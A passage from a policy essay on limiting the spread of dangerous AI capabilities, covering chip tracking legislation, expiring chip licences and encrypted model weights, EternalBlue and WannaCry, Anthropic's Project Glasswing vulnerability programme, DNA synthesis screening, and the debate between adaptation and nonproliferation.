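Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A House committee approved the House bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

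In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision to impose a tracking tool on foreign customers is hard to reconcile with the association's claim that tracking might be infeasible.

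By early December the Act had not become law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

A June version of *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. An electronic location check would qualify, but so would regular inspections or a reliable company's written assurance. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

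Even the strictest of these options would only locate chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. In 2025 Foster told Reuters he was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to propose something similar in 2027.

The Act's supporters have sometimes overstated its limits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. Huizenga's June text stated only that nothing in it directed the department to require a kill switch. It did direct the department to study further ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it allowed the department to require improved mechanisms later.

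### Chips and weights that expire

A chip that needs a renewed licence would work roughly as follows. The maker gives each chip a unique identity and a built-in way to verify the maker's digital signature. When the chip starts, its firmware, the basic software that controls it, checks for a signed licence that names this chip and has not expired. Without one, the chip does not work or runs slowly. Since an owner could set back an ordinary clock, the chip measures its own running time or counts its operations.

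No maker appears to sell an AI chip that works this way, but most of the necessary technology exists. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. James Petrie argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that a firmware update might be enough for chips like the H100, which already check that their firmware is genuine. He acknowledged that an owner could defeat this version by tampering with the hardware, though this would be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips. The update would not affect chips that smugglers already have, because nobody would install it on them.

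Developers already use a related method to protect model weights on machines they don't own. They encrypt the weights before delivering them. The customer's server then sends a signed statement of which chips and software it is using. If the developer approves them, it sends back a key that works only inside a protected part of the hardware, so the customer can query the model but can't read the file. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in customers' own data centres with this kind of protection. When the developer stops renewing the key, the customer can no longer use the file, so the developer doesn't need proof that it was deleted, which nobody can provide.

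This protection is much weaker against a hostile owner. In October 2025 researchers from American universities described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including in systems with Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that their designs were not meant to withstand physical attacks. A foreign intelligence service that owned the server could easily get physical access.

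A failure would also do more damage with encrypted weights than with expiring chips. Defeating the licence on one chip gains an attacker only that chip, and the work has to be repeated on the next. But an attacker who extracts the weights once has the whole model and can publish it, and the encryption on every other customer's copy is then useless. Encrypted weights rank above exported chips in the table because developers can revoke them today, but expiring chips would be safer to sell to a hostile buyer.

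### Ten thousand chips for 90 days

Suppose a buyer imports 10,000 H100s that stop working unless the seller renews their licences every 90 days. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips cost the buyer $250 million to $300 million.

The initial licence gives the buyer 21.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million to train its V3 model, so the buyer could repeat that run seven times. The chips could instead perform the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in about 58 days, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The buyer would then have a month to refine the model before the licence ran out.

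If the seller refuses to renew, the chips stop on day 90. If they would otherwise have lasted four years, or about 16 licence periods, the buyer loses 94 per cent of the computation it paid for. It can't train a successor on them or serve many customers. If each eight-chip server could handle 200 users, an invented figure, the whole cluster could have served 250,000 people at once.

But the buyer keeps the trained model and can still run it on a single server with unrestricted chips. That may be enough for an intelligence agency with one narrow task, and refusing the licence on day 90 would then hardly affect the agency.

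Shorter licences would leave less time for training. If the seller discovers forbidden use on a random day, a 90-day licence has 45 days left on average, enough for nearly four runs the size of V3's, while a seven-day licence has three and a half days left, less than a third of one run. But with seven-day licences the buyer would need 52 renewals a year, and a week-long fault in the licensing service would stop all of the buyer's chips.

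### Sabotage and political abuse

Nvidia's main public objection has been that attackers could also use any mechanism for switching off a chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The objection is strong against a hidden command that disables chips remotely, because a hacker who learned it could shut down hospitals and banks.

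It is much weaker against location checks, since a chip can sign a message without giving the server any control over it. An openly documented licence lies between the two. A hacker would have no shutdown command to send, but could block renewals, or steal the maker's signing key and license smuggled chips. Chips that renew a month early could keep working through a long interruption. A stolen signing key would be harder to deal with, because the maker would have to replace the matching key in every chip. Mistakes are also likely. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit.

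Buyers may worry more about the seller's government than about hackers. That government could use a licence meant to stop smuggling as leverage in a tariff dispute. The American order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 also applied to citizens of allied countries. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week, but by then Nayara had moved its email to an Indian provider.

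A seller could publish the grounds for refusal, allow appeals and refund the unused part of the licence. It could also share control, for example by requiring a neutral body to agree to any refusal. These protections would reassure an ally, but a rival would want a veto over refusals, and a seller that granted one could no longer revoke the capability.

### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals for tracking chips and claimed that experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The regulator appears to have published no technical evidence that the H20 had either.

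Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly told some suppliers to stop production. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

Beijing had reasons besides the fear of back doors to end these sales. It wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. Officials may have used the back-door accusation to justify a decision they already favoured. Still, Nvidia suffered some of the commercial harm that would come from selling a revocable product, before any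 law required it to make one.

Beijing still allowed some purchases of American chips. In January 2026, it let three of China's largest technology companies buy the much stronger H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Nvidia has since stopped selling that chip to China, but Eastland notes that it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

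### Why revocable goods attract less dependence

The more easily a seller can revoke a good, the less a rival will want to depend on it. In the example of the 10,000 chips, a buyer that expects a 5 per cent chance of refusal at each renewal would get, on average, about 11 of the 16 licence periods, or 70 per cent of the computation it would get from unrestricted chips. A domestic chip that costs the same and provides 75 per cent as much computation would be the better purchase. If the chance of refusal is only 1 per cent, the average rises to 93 per cent, and the American chip is the better purchase. The seller therefore has to convince buyers that it will rarely refuse, but the licence is useful only if the seller is willing to refuse.

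Companies do accept rented compute, even though it is easier to revoke than revocable chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that overseas data centres supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The renters had few other ways to get the best chips, and they pay as they go, so a company that loses its lease doesn't lose a $250 million investment. Companies will probably accept revocable chips more readily if sellers lease them or refund the unused years.

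A refund would not satisfy an army that expects its supply to be cut off on the first day of a war. China could reserve Huawei chips for the military and the power grid, and let its companies run shopping assistants on revocable American chips. If the United States then refused renewal, it could disrupt Chinese commerce but not the military systems it most wanted to stop.

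## Limiting the harm when a copy cannot be recalled

Nobody can disable a stolen or downloaded model file by refusing to renew its licence, but the copy loses value if better models overtake it, if defenders fix the flaws it could be used to exploit, or if its holder can't get something else they need for their plan.

### Falling behind while growing more dangerous

Chips show this ageing most clearly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025. Each year the leading machines had about 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. At that rate, a hostile state that matches the leader's computing power today and never adds to it will have 40 per cent of the leader's computing power after one year and 16 per cent after two. The margin of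 error in the growth rate (2.4 to 2.7) puts the second figure between 14 and 17 per cent.

The same chips meanwhile become more useful as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, after two years the state's chips will be able to train models that would take eight times as much computation today.

| Years after the transfer | Leader's computing power (start = 1) | State's share of the leader's | What the state's chips can do (start = 1) |
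|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 16% | 8 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 23 |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and they have something better by the time others reach it.

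The table's last column is much less certain than the third, because estimates of algorithmic improvement vary widely and the state benefits only if it learns the better methods.

A copied model can become more useful without new chips or training as its users learn to write better prompts, connect it to other programs and combine it with other models. The security researcher Bruce Schneier claimed in June 2026 that smaller open-source models could, with more sophisticated prompting, match Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*.

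How much protection comes from a copied model growing outdated depends on whether its holder has to beat a rival. In algorithmic trading, the firm with a slightly better model can take most of the profit, so a model two years behind may be worth very little. For other tasks, an old model may already be good enough. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and a better program now adds almost nothing. Similarly, a fraudster whose emails already fool most readers has little to gain from a newer model. Ageing also gives no protection against a group that can already make a pathogen with the copy it has.

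### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Software weapons can expire much more suddenly, because each one relies on a flaw that nobody has repaired. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict, argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that this makes them different in kind from other weapons, and that their lifespan depends on the flaw, the attacker and the defender. He thinks this favours great powers, which have the resources to keep replacing the weapons they lose.

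Some flaws stay secret for years, however. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits and estimated their average life expectancy at 6.9 years.

EternalBlue, a hacking tool of the US National Security Agency (NSA), ended up in hostile hands. The agency used it to break into Windows computers through their network file-sharing software. According to The Washington Post, it did so for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had obtained its tools, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

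By then EternalBlue no longer worked on computers that had the patch, but many owners had not installed it. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch came out, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next without anyone having to open an attachment. It encrypted each victim's files and demanded a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

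In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office found that the health service's computing agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April. All the infected organisations had Windows computers that were unpatched or too old to receive ordinary updates. Replacing old computers is slow and expensive, particularly when they control medical equipment.

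The outbreak slowed within hours, mostly through luck. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a web address he had found in WannaCry's code, and it turned out that the program stopped running if that address existed. On 27 June, 105 days after Microsoft's repair, another program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. NotPetya stole passwords as well, so it could spread to computers that had the repair. The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

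A published patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. If models can turn a patch into a working exploit within hours, owners who once had weeks to install it will have much less time.

A copied model that can find flaws is also harder to neutralise than EternalBlue, because the attacker can use it to find another flaw after each repair. The attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders have to find and repair every flaw the model could detect before the attacker finds it. If a program has 20 such flaws and defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of repairing each one in time, the chance that they repair all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

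### Head starts for defenders

Defenders have a better chance if they get the stronger model first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

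Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws found by its models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, nearly two-thirds of them without outside review. Maintainers had repaired 629 of the reported flaws, or 12 per cent.

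Maintainers had repaired 97 flaws by 22 May, so over the next 164 days they averaged 3.2 repairs a day. At that rate they would need almost four more years to clear the 4,458 reports still open, and most of the possible flaws have not reached them yet. This estimate is rough because some reports are mistaken or duplicates, many arrived recently, and Anthropic may have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But a repair protects only the users who install it.

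*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's own total is 629 fixed flaws, and some of the difference may be because it updates the ledger in infrequent batches. By either count, maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws reported to them.

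VulnCheck also found that attackers were known to have used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because attackers would find the flaws already repaired. We would need to know how many attackers tried to use the flaws to tell which explanation is right.

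Poor reports take up time that maintainers need for repairs. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. This is compatible with the 94 per cent that outside firms confirmed, because one project is a small sample and Anthropic now sends many reports without outside review. Without that review, volunteers are doing checks that paid reviewers used to do. In October the company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

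The head start may also have been shorter than it seemed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check it. If Schneier is right, attackers could already have been finding some of the same flaws with the models they had.

OpenAI reports far more repairs through its programme, Daybreak. According to *Daybreak* (2026), the company's Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. People marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks classified over 500,000 as fixed. These figures do not measure the benefit of a restricted model, because they come from a separate tool for developers, not GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders. OpenAI doesn't say how serious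 the flaws were.

Ownership probably explains much of the difference in speed. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can tell an employee to repair it. Anthropic's business customers used a generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects often have no one free to make repairs. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

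OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to put more effort into repairing flaws. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays security experts to check reports and prepare repairs with maintainers, and it merged dozens of repairs in its first five days. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

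Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber skills, so defenders need to finish repairing flaws within roughly that time. Individual repairs are fast enough. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, though that average presumably left out the flaws still waiting. The problem is the backlog, since 88 per cent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unrepaired almost seven months after Glasswing began.

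Others could take longer than usual to match Mythos because it was such a large advance. At the launch, Anthropic's Logan Graham urged people to prepare for similar capabilities to become widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". But at the present rate of repair, even two years would be too short to finish the work. So far, a head start has helped companies that can repair their own software much more than volunteer maintainers.

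### Guarding what a model cannot supply

Some defences work without any repair. Anthropic recommends that organisations require a second proof of identity at login, for instance, because this stops many attackers who have stolen a password. The protection is the same whichever model wrote the email that tricked an employee into revealing the password.

Screening DNA orders is a similar safeguard in biology. Someone who wants to make a virus from its published genetic sequence will usually order DNA from a company, which can check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest such screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, to prevent harm even after the necessary knowledge has spread.

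Screening is common but far from universal. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, promise to screen orders and customers. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, but an attacker can look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent. Most countries do not require screening. In 2024 the United States published a policy that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

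Even suppliers that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Each supplier saw only its own small order, which was harmless alone. Buyers can hide their purpose by splitting up orders, as they can with rented chips, and the remedy would be similar: a shared record that lets suppliers add orders together. Suppliers are reluctant to share such records because customers want to keep their research secret.

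AI can also weaken screening. Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* in 2025 that protein-design models could rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After several software makers updated their products, the products caught about 97 per cent of the rewritten versions most likely to work. A few software makers can protect many suppliers at once with such a repair, whereas the repair for EternalBlue depended on the owners of millions of computers installing it. Buyers could eventually avoid screening by making DNA on machines in their own laboratories, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines.

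### Adaptation or nonproliferation

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, thinks governments should rely mainly on defences like these. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that as training becomes cheaper, a government trying to block a capability would have to watch more and more people, which would be unrealistic and authoritarian. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare.

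Some security professionals add that controls mostly hinder people who obey them. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand*, written while Anthropic's Fable model was offline in June 2026, argues that export controls can slow the spread of AI, but that the delay is unlikely to bring a lasting advantage if others keep developing the same capability. It also warns that defenders may lose access to models while attackers use whatever they can find.

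Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what preparation could involve. They assume a capability has already spread and look for later points at which to prevent harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, and less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open the files. It can also place false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't be sure which to believe. Backup power for hospitals and regular practice in restarting the electricity grid can similarly limit the harm from a successful attack on infrastructure.

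Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI capabilities, not replace them. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage could be permanent.

An engineered pandemic is the strongest case against relying on adaptation. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast, but about 1.5 million people had already died. Better AI might help defenders develop vaccines faster, but perhaps not fast enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They want governments to identify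 capabilities that strongly favour attackers early, and to be ready to restrict their spread.

Much of this disagreement depends on when defenders can do their work. They can repair software, stockpile masks and improve DNA screening before anyone attacks, so an adaptation buffer helps with all three. But they usually can't make a vaccine for a new virus until they have the virus or its sequence, so that work starts after the attack, however long the buffer was.

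Controls can lengthen the time defenders have before a capability spreads, so someone who favours adaptation still has reason to support some of them. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and the capability would otherwise reach attackers in five. Controls that add eight months would let defenders finish a month early. A three-month delay would leave them four months short, though an unfinished defence may prevent some attacks.

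Toner's approach therefore fits cyber security fairly well, if governments and companies pay for repairing flaws as well as finding them. It fits engineered pathogens much less well. If a model could substantially help a small group cause a pandemic, there is a strong case for keeping its weights secret or removing the dangerous knowledge before release, even if that only delays the capability's spread.
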